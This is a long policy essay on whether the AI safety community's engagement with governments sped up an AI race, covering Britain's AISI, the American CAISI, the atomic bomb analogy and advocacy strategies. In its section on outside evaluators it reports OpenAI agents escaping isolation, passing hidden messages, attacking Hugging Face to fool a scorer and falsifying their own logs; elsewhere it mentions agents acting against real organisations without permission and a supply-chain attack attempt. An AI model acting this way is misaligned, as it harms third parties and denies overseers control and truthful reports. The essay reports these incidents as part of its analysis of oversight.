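*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump from September 2026, when he was dismissing the danger of an AI takeover as a hoax: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He may have absorbed what the AI safety community said about AI's power and rejected what it said about the danger, or he may talk that way about any industry he wants America to lead.

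China offers a rough comparison, because its government embraced AI early and the AI safety community lobbied Beijing far less than Washington. Chinese planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This could suggest that a government left to itself will spread AI through its economy and army without chasing AGI. But Chinese companies also had less money and fewer chips, and a government whose companies cannot afford the most expensive route to AGI has another reason to focus on applying AI widely. Zhipu, one of the best-known Chinese AI companies, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

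### Kasten and Herd on telling governments about AGI

In March 2025 Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, argued that governments were already "AI-pilled", or convinced that AI matters, even if they did not yet believe in AGI or superintelligence. In his view, they were doing most of what someone who wanted to speed up AGI would ask of them, so telling them about AGI carried less risk than letting them continue as they were.

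Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, replied that governments would probably slow down if they learned that AGI might cause extinction, but that they could also decide to build it first and promise to be careful near the end. Even if researchers solved alignment, he thought, an AGI that reliably obeyed its owner could help a bad government build a police state that nobody could ever overthrow. He did not think the current American or Chinese government looked like a good owner.

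Herd's *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) developed this argument at greater length a few days later. He expected national security staff to grasp AGI's importance before elected politicians did. He imagined "a couple of guys" visiting each laboratory and politely asking to follow its progress, with the law in the background if anyone refused, so they would not need to nationalise anything. He thought they could use laws including the export rules and the Defense Production Act. Within 15 months, Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and the Commerce Department had used the export rules against it. Herd's earlier post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?*, had made the basic point that a government does not have to make AGI to control it, because it has a monopoly on force.

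Herd did not think this absolved advocates. Fewer independent AGI projects would mean fewer chances for a reckless or malicious one, so if states are eventually going to take control, it may be better for them to do so while only a few companies have the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly cooperated to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. But early state control could turn a race between companies into a race between governments with a history of distrust. Herd could not say which effect was larger.

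Kasten was right that governments were already supporting AI development. But in March 2025 none had a crash programme to build AGI, so they could still have moved much faster. Herd's argument also weakens the defence that governments would have pursued AI anyway. Even if state control was certain, an advocate who brought it forward by two years might have prevented AGI from spreading or started a worse race, and would bear some responsibility for either.

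### Do states always lock down strategic technology?

By August 2026 Leicht was treating state control as close to a historical law. States began by disarming warlords and aristocrats, he wrote, and have kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing each new source of power, from tanks and missiles to surveillance and supercomputers. He allowed for exceptions such as the printing press, which spread because the political authorities of the time were too weak to stop it, and strong encryption, which escaped American controls in the 1990s because it was too hard to control.

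Leicht thinks AI is easier for governments to keep under control because it depends on huge data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. The leading companies need officials' permission to keep going, while officials need the companies to maintain the country's lead and support the stock market. A government that controlled the best AI could also use it to watch for anyone else building something similar.

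The record is more mixed than this suggests. Herd judges that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missiles moderately, but failed with cryptography. AI shares features with all three. Chips and data centres are heavy and easy to find, but a finished model is a file, and anyone can already download the best Chinese ones. Leicht expects the first big fight over control to be about models like these.

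Leicht's pattern is also more about states controlling a technology than about speeding up its development. A state can keep a technology from its enemies and its own citizens without developing it any faster. If he is right, the AI safety community is probably not to blame for the security agencies' interest in AI, but it could still be partly to blame for an AI race.

### What the hacking models changed

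In his account of 2026, Leicht gives events more weight than arguments. Before Trump's June order on testing new models, small banks had told Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, that they were worried about cyberattacks. Sacks fought hard against the first version of the order, but according to Leicht he won only a short delay and a shorter period for the government to examine each model. The officials who made the decision had little background in technology policy and little patience for its debates, but they were afraid of what the models could do.

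This was a reversal for an administration that had cancelled Biden's safety rules on its first day. Years of warnings about extinction had not persuaded it to inspect AI models. Once models could find and exploit software flaws, it changed its mind within months.

The best-known break-in, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents, came too late to cause the June order or the export restrictions on Anthropic. Both responded to what models might do in the wrong hands. The attack probably mattered more in Congress, and it made existing controls harder to remove. Leicht describes a ratchet in which officials overreach, retreat after an outcry, and keep part of what they took.

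Hugging Face's experience complicated the case for control. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), the blogger henryaj quotes the company's account of how it investigated the attack. The company first sent its records to leading American models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It instead used GLM 5.2, a downloadable Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. An official could have concluded that restrictions sometimes deprive victims of the tools they need to defend themselves. But according to Leicht, American officials were considering restrictions on downloadable models.

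The events of 2026 partly support the defence. A government that ignores talk of misalignment will still step in when AI threatens banks and networks, and some company would eventually have built a model capable of threatening them. But the model that first caused alarm came from Anthropic, which has close ties to the community and chose to treat the model as dangerous. A less cautious company might have released it quietly, and officials might have learned about its abilities only when criminals used them.

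henryaj has a deeper objection, which is that the community helped to create the technology governments are now reacting to. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both early effective altruists, helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. It turned systems that merely continued a piece of text into useful assistants. Other effective altruists worked on scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. Those predictions made it far less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. Amodei then pressed OpenAI to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer for its next language model, while many of his colleagues doubted that it would work.

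henryaj argues that it is not obvious anyone else was about to spend that kind of money. That may be true of 2019, but Google's researchers had published the design behind these models in 2017, and Google had plenty of chips. Somebody would probably have built a very large one within a few years. The objection is also about research rather than lobbying, so it could be correct without implicating the people who advised governments. It does show that the defence takes the models' timing for granted. Governments might well have reacted the same way to the same models, but without the community those models might have arrived later.

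### How independent is the evidence?

Jason Matheny's career complicates the claim that the events of 2017 to 2021 prove what governments would have done on their own. Matheny, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, was running the intelligence research agency IARPA in 2017. That summer, Harvard's Belfer Center published a study of AI and national security written for him. The study recommended that the Pentagon run AI war games and invest more in AI because adversaries such as China were doing so, according to Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* (2017). The Washington Times (2017) quotes its warning that superintelligence could pose "a potentially existential threat to humanity". An official with roots in the AI safety community was thus already receiving, and helping to circulate, advice that combined a warning about AI with a call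 to compete.

Matheny then joined the National Security Commission on AI. LittleSis, a database of powerful people and their connections, records that Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, nominated him. Matheny's name is on the commission's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), in which the commissioners asked for more spending on AI research and faster adoption of AI by the Pentagon. In 2021 they called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

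Matheny was one of 15 commissioners, however. The others included Eric Schmidt, executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Robert Work, who had started Project Maven. Without Matheny, that group would probably still have advised the Pentagon to buy as much AI. Its advice on spending had a limited effect in any case. Five times the 2021 request would have been about $4 billion, and the Pentagon asked for less than half of that for 2024. Matheny may have made more difference to the commission's advice on chips. The Harvard study cannot have prompted Maven, because it came out after Work's memorandum, and it is unlikely to explain a plan that Chinese officials finished in early July.

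China's plan has a more distant connection to the community. Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, wrote that China had its "Sputnik moment" when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players. DeepMind had found some of its first investors through the rationalists, but Google had bought the company in 2014 and was investing heavily in AI anyway. The community has at least a distant connection to nearly everything in modern AI, which makes the effects of its lobbying harder to isolate.

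### The atomic bomb

People on both sides of this dispute cite the case of Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany. In September 1933 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. He kept the idea quiet for years and urged colleagues to do the same. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in late 1938, he began to fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to write.

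They asked for less than people tend to remember, mainly regular contact between the government and the physicists, a supply of uranium, and help funding experiments. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which provided $6,000 for the experiments. The American effort remained small and slow for two years.

British scientists did more to change this. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need far less of the rare isotope uranium-235 than physicists had assumed. A British government committee, code-named MAUD, examined the idea and reported in July 1941 that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of the material would work, and that enough for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. The chairman of Roosevelt's committee locked the British papers in his safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who had flown over to find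 out why nobody was replying, took the case to leading American scientists. Roosevelt approved a serious programme on 9 October 1941, 26 months after the date on Einstein's letter.

Germany was never close to building an atomic bomb. Belfield (2022) recounts in *Are you really in a race?* that the Nazi leadership decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and weapons factories needed the workers and materials. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not rule out that the reaction would set fire to the atmosphere. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, resigned when he learned in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and was the only scientist to leave for that reason.

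Belfield published this account two years before Aschenbrenner's essay, as a warning to people who worried about AI. He feared they would convince themselves that there was an "AGI gap" with China and campaign for an American sprint when China was not sprinting. He defined a sprint as spending at the Manhattan Project's peak rate, 0.4% of American GDP, or about $84 billion a year at the time. The Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 was about 2% of that. Private companies have since spent far more, but to serve customers and investors as well as the state.

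Belfield thinks the physicists' advocacy and labour may have brought the bomb forward by a decade, because the United States would have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime. He also thinks the date mattered, because early proposals for international control failed partly due to Stalin's paranoia, and Stalin died in March 1953. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, Soviet leaders might have been more willing to negotiate. If so, scientists can share responsibility for a weapon even though someone would eventually have built it without them.

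The American government responded slowly to Einstein's letter, so it is hard to credit the letter alone with speeding up the bomb by a decade. The MAUD report would probably still have reached Washington in 1941 without it. But if Szilard, Frisch, Peierls, Oliphant and the others who pressed the case had all been absent, a government at war might have spent its money elsewhere. The size of the effect depends on how many people one imagines removing. Similarly, American AI policy would probably look much the same today if Aschenbrenner had never published. If the AI safety community had never formed, and so had never helped to start and fund the laboratories, no one can say with any confidence what governments would now be reacting to.

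Some of Belfield's readers thought he was judging the physicists with hindsight. In 1939 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb, and one reader thought the scientists had been right to act on the possibility. Belfield agreed that their choice was defensible at the time, but he was more troubled that the work continued after they learned there was no Nazi bomb. Another reader objected to his choice of cases. His other main example was the missile gap, in which American intelligence predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles and in 1961 found four. But the Americans had also underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting it to need a decade to build its first atomic bomb when it took four years. Belfield replied that he was telling a cautionary tale and had not claimed that governments usually overestimate their rivals.

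The comparison with the bomb also fails because Szilard wanted the government to build something, while most of the scientists who warned about AI in 2023 wanted it to impose limits. Aschenbrenner, and Amodei with his entente of democracies, resemble Szilard more closely than Hinton and Bengio do. One of Belfield's readers mentioned a closer parallel for the campaigners. Japan, which tested biological weapons on people in China, supposedly began its programme because Western writing about the dangers of germ warfare and the need to ban it led Japanese officials to assume that other countries already had such weapons.

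The bomb also had no private customers, since only a government could pay for it or use it. In 1939 only a few scientists understood that it was possible, so their silence might have delayed it. By 2023 companies were selling AI to anyone with an internet connection, and governments would have noticed it even if no scientist had spoken up.

China is also a different rival from Germany, which had no serious bomb programme. China has many AI companies, and their best downloadable models are only months behind. Americans who want to stay ahead in useful AI are therefore in a real contest, but those who want to reach superintelligence before China may be repeating the physicists' mistake, if Rendall and colleagues are right about Chinese intentions. The mistake would also be harder to discover. Satellite photographs helped settle the argument over the missile gap, but a photograph of a data centre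 does not show what its models can do, and tests of that are often unreliable.

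## What lasting capacity did early engagement build?

Even if governments were always going to take up AI, they might have done so without staff who could test it. Defenders of the AI safety community's work with governments say it left behind expertise and institutions that matter now. Their best example is Britain's AISI, which has outlasted two changes of prime minister and tests some of the most capable models before their release. Its American counterpart also survived, but had little say when Trump's officials blocked Anthropic's models in June 2026.

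Two questions matter more than whether an institution has survived: whether its work changed anyone's decisions, and whether the government would have built something similar without the AI safety community. Survival alone proves little, since governments keep plenty of useless offices open.

### Britain's institute

Sunak's taskforce became AISI around the time of the Bletchley summit. AISI reported that by February 2024 it had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, taken on 23 more researchers and begun testing models before release. It now has more than 100 technical staff. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its American counterpart receives $10 million a year, and AISI's budget is about eight times that, or roughly $80 million.

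The Conservatives lost power in July 2024, and Labour kept the institute. In 2026 Andy Burnham's new government moved it into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI before the Bletchley summit.

AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was among the few organisations to see Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But it has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) explains. Its access also depends on the US government. On its face, the American ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covered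 AISI's staff.

Some of AISI's most important tests use cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must break into by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. AISI found that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months building the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find.

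AISI announced on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had broken in anyway, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 worth of computing. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. De Zoete said his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

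AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. They are a better guide to what someone who stole the model, or a government with an unrestricted copy, could do.

It is hard to find a major decision that these results changed. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it about a week later. OpenAI had already rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level on its own scale. AISI's results supported that rating, but there is no public sign that they affected the release.

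Smaller changes are easier to find. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI had identified many vulnerabilities in AI models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards, some of which had led to fixes. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences immediately.

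Voluntary testing also has clear limits, because AISI can only advise companies and cannot stop one that ignores it. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's work had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach.

AISI has also caused the kind of accident it exists to prevent. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that during a routine hacking test, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which a hacker corrupts software that other people will install. AISI responded responsibly by publishing its findings and tightening the security of its tests, but any organisation that tests dangerous models creates some danger, and a defence of AISI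 has to account for that danger.

Britain probably would not have built AISI in this form without the AI safety community. Ian Hogarth, its first chair, was already a public critic of the AI race. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. Without such people, Sunak might have given the taskforce's £100 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's existing national institute for AI, or to British companies.

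### The American institute

The Biden administration announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it inside NIST, the federal standards agency. Paul Christiano, an early effective altruist, became its head of AI safety. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. By the end of the year it and AISI had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

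The institute nearly closed after Trump returned to office. In February 2025 its director left, and news reports said NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires, including much of the institute's staff. But in June the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI instead of closing it. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the decision as continuing the institute's core mission and credited support from both parties and from industry. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found a way for an attacker to take over the computer systems that its ChatGPT Agent was using, and said it had fixed the flaw within one business day.

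In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Leicht called CAISI's recovery an "unlikely return from what seemed like a deathbed" and thought it showed that a good enough agency gets invited back even when officials are frightened.

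The events of June suggest officials wanted CAISI's tests more than its advice. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government blocked it, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But CAISI's results apparently made little difference to the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

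The same month, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that somebody had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings. If there was such an order, CAISI did not fully comply at first. It published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June, and in July AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. By August, Congress was asking about CAISI's silence.

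CAISI's position has since become more precarious. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News they feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to Trump could bring it more attention and money.

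Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, thinks CAISI should have close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is about ten times its current allocation.

The community can claim less credit in the United States than in Britain. Congress asked NIST in 2020 to write a framework for managing the risks of AI, and NIST published it in January 2023, before the public warnings of that spring. Even without the community's efforts, some federal office would probably have been evaluating AI by 2026, but it might not have had people able to test the most advanced models, or agreements with the companies that make them.

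### What the new names changed

Critics argue that the institutes' new names narrowed their purpose from safety in general to national security. In Britain, Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the word "Security" better reflected AISI's focus. He gave examples of ways people might misuse AI, namely chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His examples did not include misalignment, the danger that had most worried the community.

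The new name seems to have changed how ministers describe AISI more than what its researchers do. In November 2025 AISI published tests of several Claude models for misalignment, and in April 2026 it tested whether leading models would sabotage AI safety research. Its Alignment Project had by then chosen 60 research projects to support and raised £27 million with its partners. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

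The change was greater in the United States. When CAISI got its name, Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also assess American adversaries' AI systems, resist foreign regulation that the United States considers unnecessary, and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

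A centre with that job can still catch a dangerous model. Its staff have written about AI agents that cheat on tests, which can be a sign of misalignment. But its list of duties offers little support for studying how people might lose control of AI and plenty for measuring America's lead over China. The community wanted a body that would treat AI as a shared danger, but the one it got in the United States also tracks which country is ahead.

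### What testing gives the state

When a test shows that a model can break into a hardened network for $168, people who run such networks learn of the threat, and intelligence agencies learn what they could do with the model. Network defenders and attackers often work for the same organisation. The NCSC, for example, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Adam Beaumont, who ran AISI until recently, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ. AISI shares some of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. NIST expects CAISI to develop tests with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

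This objection has some force, but the agencies had other ways to find out. AI companies test their own models for hacking ability, publish many of the results, and sell directly to the Pentagon. The NSA was reportedly already using Mythos, and it doesn't need a small civilian office for hacking expertise. AISI's extra knowledge may matter more to Britain, which has no frontier AI company of its own.

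Publication also lets banks, hospitals and legislators, as well as spies, benefit from results that would otherwise help mostly the agencies that receive them. If officials did silence CAISI in 2026, they strengthened this objection.

Early access to models can also become a means of control. AISI and its American counterpart got companies used to handing over models before release, at first voluntarily. Trump's order of June 2026 relies on the same habit, but the NSA chooses which models the order covers. Because companies were already used to cooperating, officials probably met less resistance, though nobody has shown that they copied the idea from the institutes.

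But the government did not need early access for its harshest use of power. It used export controls much older than either institute to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their release. Closing CAISI would not have prevented this, and would have left the intelligence agencies with fewer rivals inside the government. Leicht wants civilian agencies to stay involved for this reason, since Congress can supervise them more easily, and on that view even a weak CAISI is worth having.

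### Outside evaluators

Non-profits that examine AI systems are another check on both companies and the state. METR, which grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded, measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks and assesses whether they could become dangerous. Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and much of its early funding came from Open Philanthropy.

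After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

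The agents worked out how to produce the secret codes that would prove they had finished their tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Some also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated.

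OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it limited the inquiry to seven questions and mostly to a single week, and it could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators said they had disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity. There was so much material that they relied largely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, and that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, an AI model analysing the records failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

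Commenters in the LessWrong thread on the report, also called *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, praised the investigators but criticised these terms. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR and Redwood need OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the next incident, and wanted investigators to have the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that examines plane crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when the team's first two days proved too short. METR says investigators need to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

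Despite its limits, the report gave outsiders something to compare with OpenAI's own account. Almost nobody outside the AI companies could have written it, and METR and Redwood would probably not exist without the AI safety community. However, they grew mainly out of its technical research, not its lobbying. Both organisations would probably exist even if nobody in the community had ever spoken to a minister or a senator. They therefore count in favour of the community, but only weakly in favour of its courting of governments.

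Independent evaluators may become more valuable to governments. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would give them a formal role. Leicht argues that if evaluators become better at testing than the NSA, the intelligence agencies will find it harder to claim that only they can oversee AI. He does not expect this to stop a government determined to take control, but he thinks many officials would be glad to leave oversight to someone else.

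### Trained people and a closed office

The evidence about fellowships is thin. GovAI reported that alumni of its programmes went on to the US Senate, AISI and Google DeepMind in 2025. Horizon's fellows had already worked in Congress and several departments. Lists like these show that the programmes helped people get jobs, but not what those people changed or whether equally able people would otherwise have filled the same posts.

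Trump has since repealed or loosened the two policies that the community's experts most clearly influenced, Biden's executive order and the chip controls. But an official who learned to interpret safety tests in 2023 could still do so in 2026, even if the policy they had worked on was gone.

Some of what the community built did not last. The Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington, opened in 2023 and drafted a bill to license the most advanced AI, but nobody in Congress introduced it. In 2025 the group ran out of money and closed. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed publicly for donations that spring and complained that the community's funders spent far too much on research and too little on advocacy.

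The group's closure doesn't show that its ideas were wrong. Little more than a year later, the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for the kind of strict limits it had spent two years explaining to congressional staff. Research centres and fellowships found it easier to get money from the same funders, so the capacity that survived was better suited to advising officials than to getting a law passed.

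### A worked trade-off

Suppose advocacy makes a government start building very powerful AI sooner but also makes it more likely to do so carefully. Whether the added care outweighs the earlier start depends on quantities nobody has measured, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how they combine.

Assume the government will eventually start the programme whatever anyone says. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if it uses competent safeguards and 20% if it does not. Without advocacy, there is a 30% chance that it will use competent safeguards, so the overall risk is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%.

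Advocacy trains officials and creates a testing institute, which raises the chance of competent safeguards to 40%. That alone would cut the overall risk to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%. But advocacy also excites officials about AI's power, so they start six months earlier. Each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, which brings the total to 14.6%. Overall, advocacy has reduced the risk by 0.9 points.

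Better safeguards reduce the risk by 1.5 points and each month of acceleration adds 0.1 points, so advocacy breaks even if it brings the programme forward by 15 months. If the acceleration is instead fixed at six months, it adds 0.6 points of risk. Each extra percentage point in the chance of competent safeguards reduces the risk by 0.15 points, so advocacy must raise that chance by more than 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4 points to reduce the risk overall.

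Whether advocacy does net good or harm depends mainly on how much it changes the chance of competent safeguards. If it raises that chance by 10 percentage points, as originally assumed, it still has a small net benefit even if the programme starts a full year sooner. If the gain is only 2 points, starting six months sooner is enough to make advocacy harmful. If advocacy makes safeguards less likely, for instance by provoking officials into pushing careful people aside, it does harm even if the programme starts no sooner.

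The example is generous to advocates in assuming that the government would have started the programme without them. If there was about a 6% chance that it never would have, and nobody else would have built anything as dangerous, the whole benefit disappears. But private companies probably would have built something as dangerous.

A gain of more than 4 points is most plausible in Britain, where AISI has the staff, money and political support to influence how a government handles AI. But Britain is unlikely to run such a programme. The United States is much more likely to run one, yet its officials gave little weight to their own testers' findings in June 2026 when they made their most important decision about an AI model.

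## What should AI safety advocates do differently?

People who think the AI safety community mishandled governments disagree about what it should do now. Their advice depends largely on whether they believe that advocacy changed what governments did, and that governments had already committed to AI by the time advocates reached them.

| Did advocacy change much? | Were states already committed? | Strategy that follows | How it could fail |
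|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Drop talk of a race and seek an agreement with China, or stop alerting officials to AI and improve institutions in general | Companies and generals keep talking about a race |
| Yes | Yes | Stay inside government and spread authority over AI among several bodies | Officials ignore those bodies when a decision matters |
| No | No | Tell legislators and the public plainly that AI could cause extinction | They remember only that AI is powerful |
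| No | Yes | Build a mass movement that politicians have to respect | Other grievances push extinction aside |

Few people fit into just one row, since advocacy may have mattered a great deal for chip exports and hardly at all for drone software. Some critics also want the community to break with AI companies, because they think it did more harm by helping to build them than by talking to officials.

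### Working for an agreement

The obvious remedy for anyone who thinks that talk of national security fed the race is to stop talking that way and press for an agreement with China. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a LessWrong post, describes one camp that wants its own company or country to build superintelligence first, because capitalism, weak regulation or China supposedly makes it inevitable. Another camp opposes racing because it could end in extinction or tyranny. The post argues that this division is counterproductive and that people should first try to stop the race through international coordination, then look for a safer way to build superintelligence.

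In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that depends on a deal between the United States and China by 2029. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on it, tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on much as it does now and about 19% with a strong international agreement. His earlier estimate with an agreement was 7%, so he has become less confident that diplomacy would be enough.

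This strategy assumes that the community's language changed what officials did. It probably did in a few cases, but companies and generals would keep talking about China even if every safety advocate stopped. The more certain benefit is in China, where researchers who want guardrails would have less reason to think that "safety" means containment.

Advocates can stop framing AI as a race and still appeal to national security. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences because each expected to be safer with the limits. Officials who would dismiss an appeal to humanity might accept a similar argument for limiting AI.

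An agreement could also backfire by putting AI in worse hands. Tetraspace, in *Alignment to Evil*, points out that governments would probably run any shutdown and would therefore decide how it ended. Governments might use the extra time to set up a project that could solve alignment, only for authoritarians to capture it. Tetraspace takes some comfort in thinking that authoritarians are stupid. A better answer is that a race carries the same danger with fewer checks, because the winner has no treaty partner watching it.

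Other critics fear that a halt would never end, and complain that a treaty proposed by MIRI has no exit plan. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear baffling. She compares these critics to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as they think.

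### Telling legislators plainly

ControlAI, Gabriel Alfour's campaign group, believes that most politicians have never heard the real warning. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *open letter to doomers* summarises its "Direct Institutional Plan" as working out how to stop AI, then persuading the people who together could do it, mostly legislators. By the commenter's account, ControlAI had spoken with more than 100 British politicians. In Canada, one of its staff got a cross-party group of MPs on record about the danger, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

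By mid-2026, 39 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023, according to a campaigner who briefs European officials. Eighteen were Republicans and 21 were Democrats, which suggests that the subject was less partisan than it was reputed to be, at least before Trump began calling it a hoax.

This number grew from 5 members of Congress to 39 over 40 months, doubling about every 13 months on average. The campaigner's claim that it doubles about every five and a half months therefore cannot describe the whole period. The 39 members are only 7% of Congress, and most of them had done little more than raise the subject.

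Those who favour plain speaking blame the community's own caution for some of this. In one case, about ten civil society groups prepared a joint submission to an international consultation on AI. Most had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, but the submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the groups feared that officials who disagreed about one danger would ignore the rest. That is a reasonable way to get a meeting, but it gives officials no specific danger to act on.

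Officials also hear from industry far more often than from safety advocates. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry (10 of them with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics.

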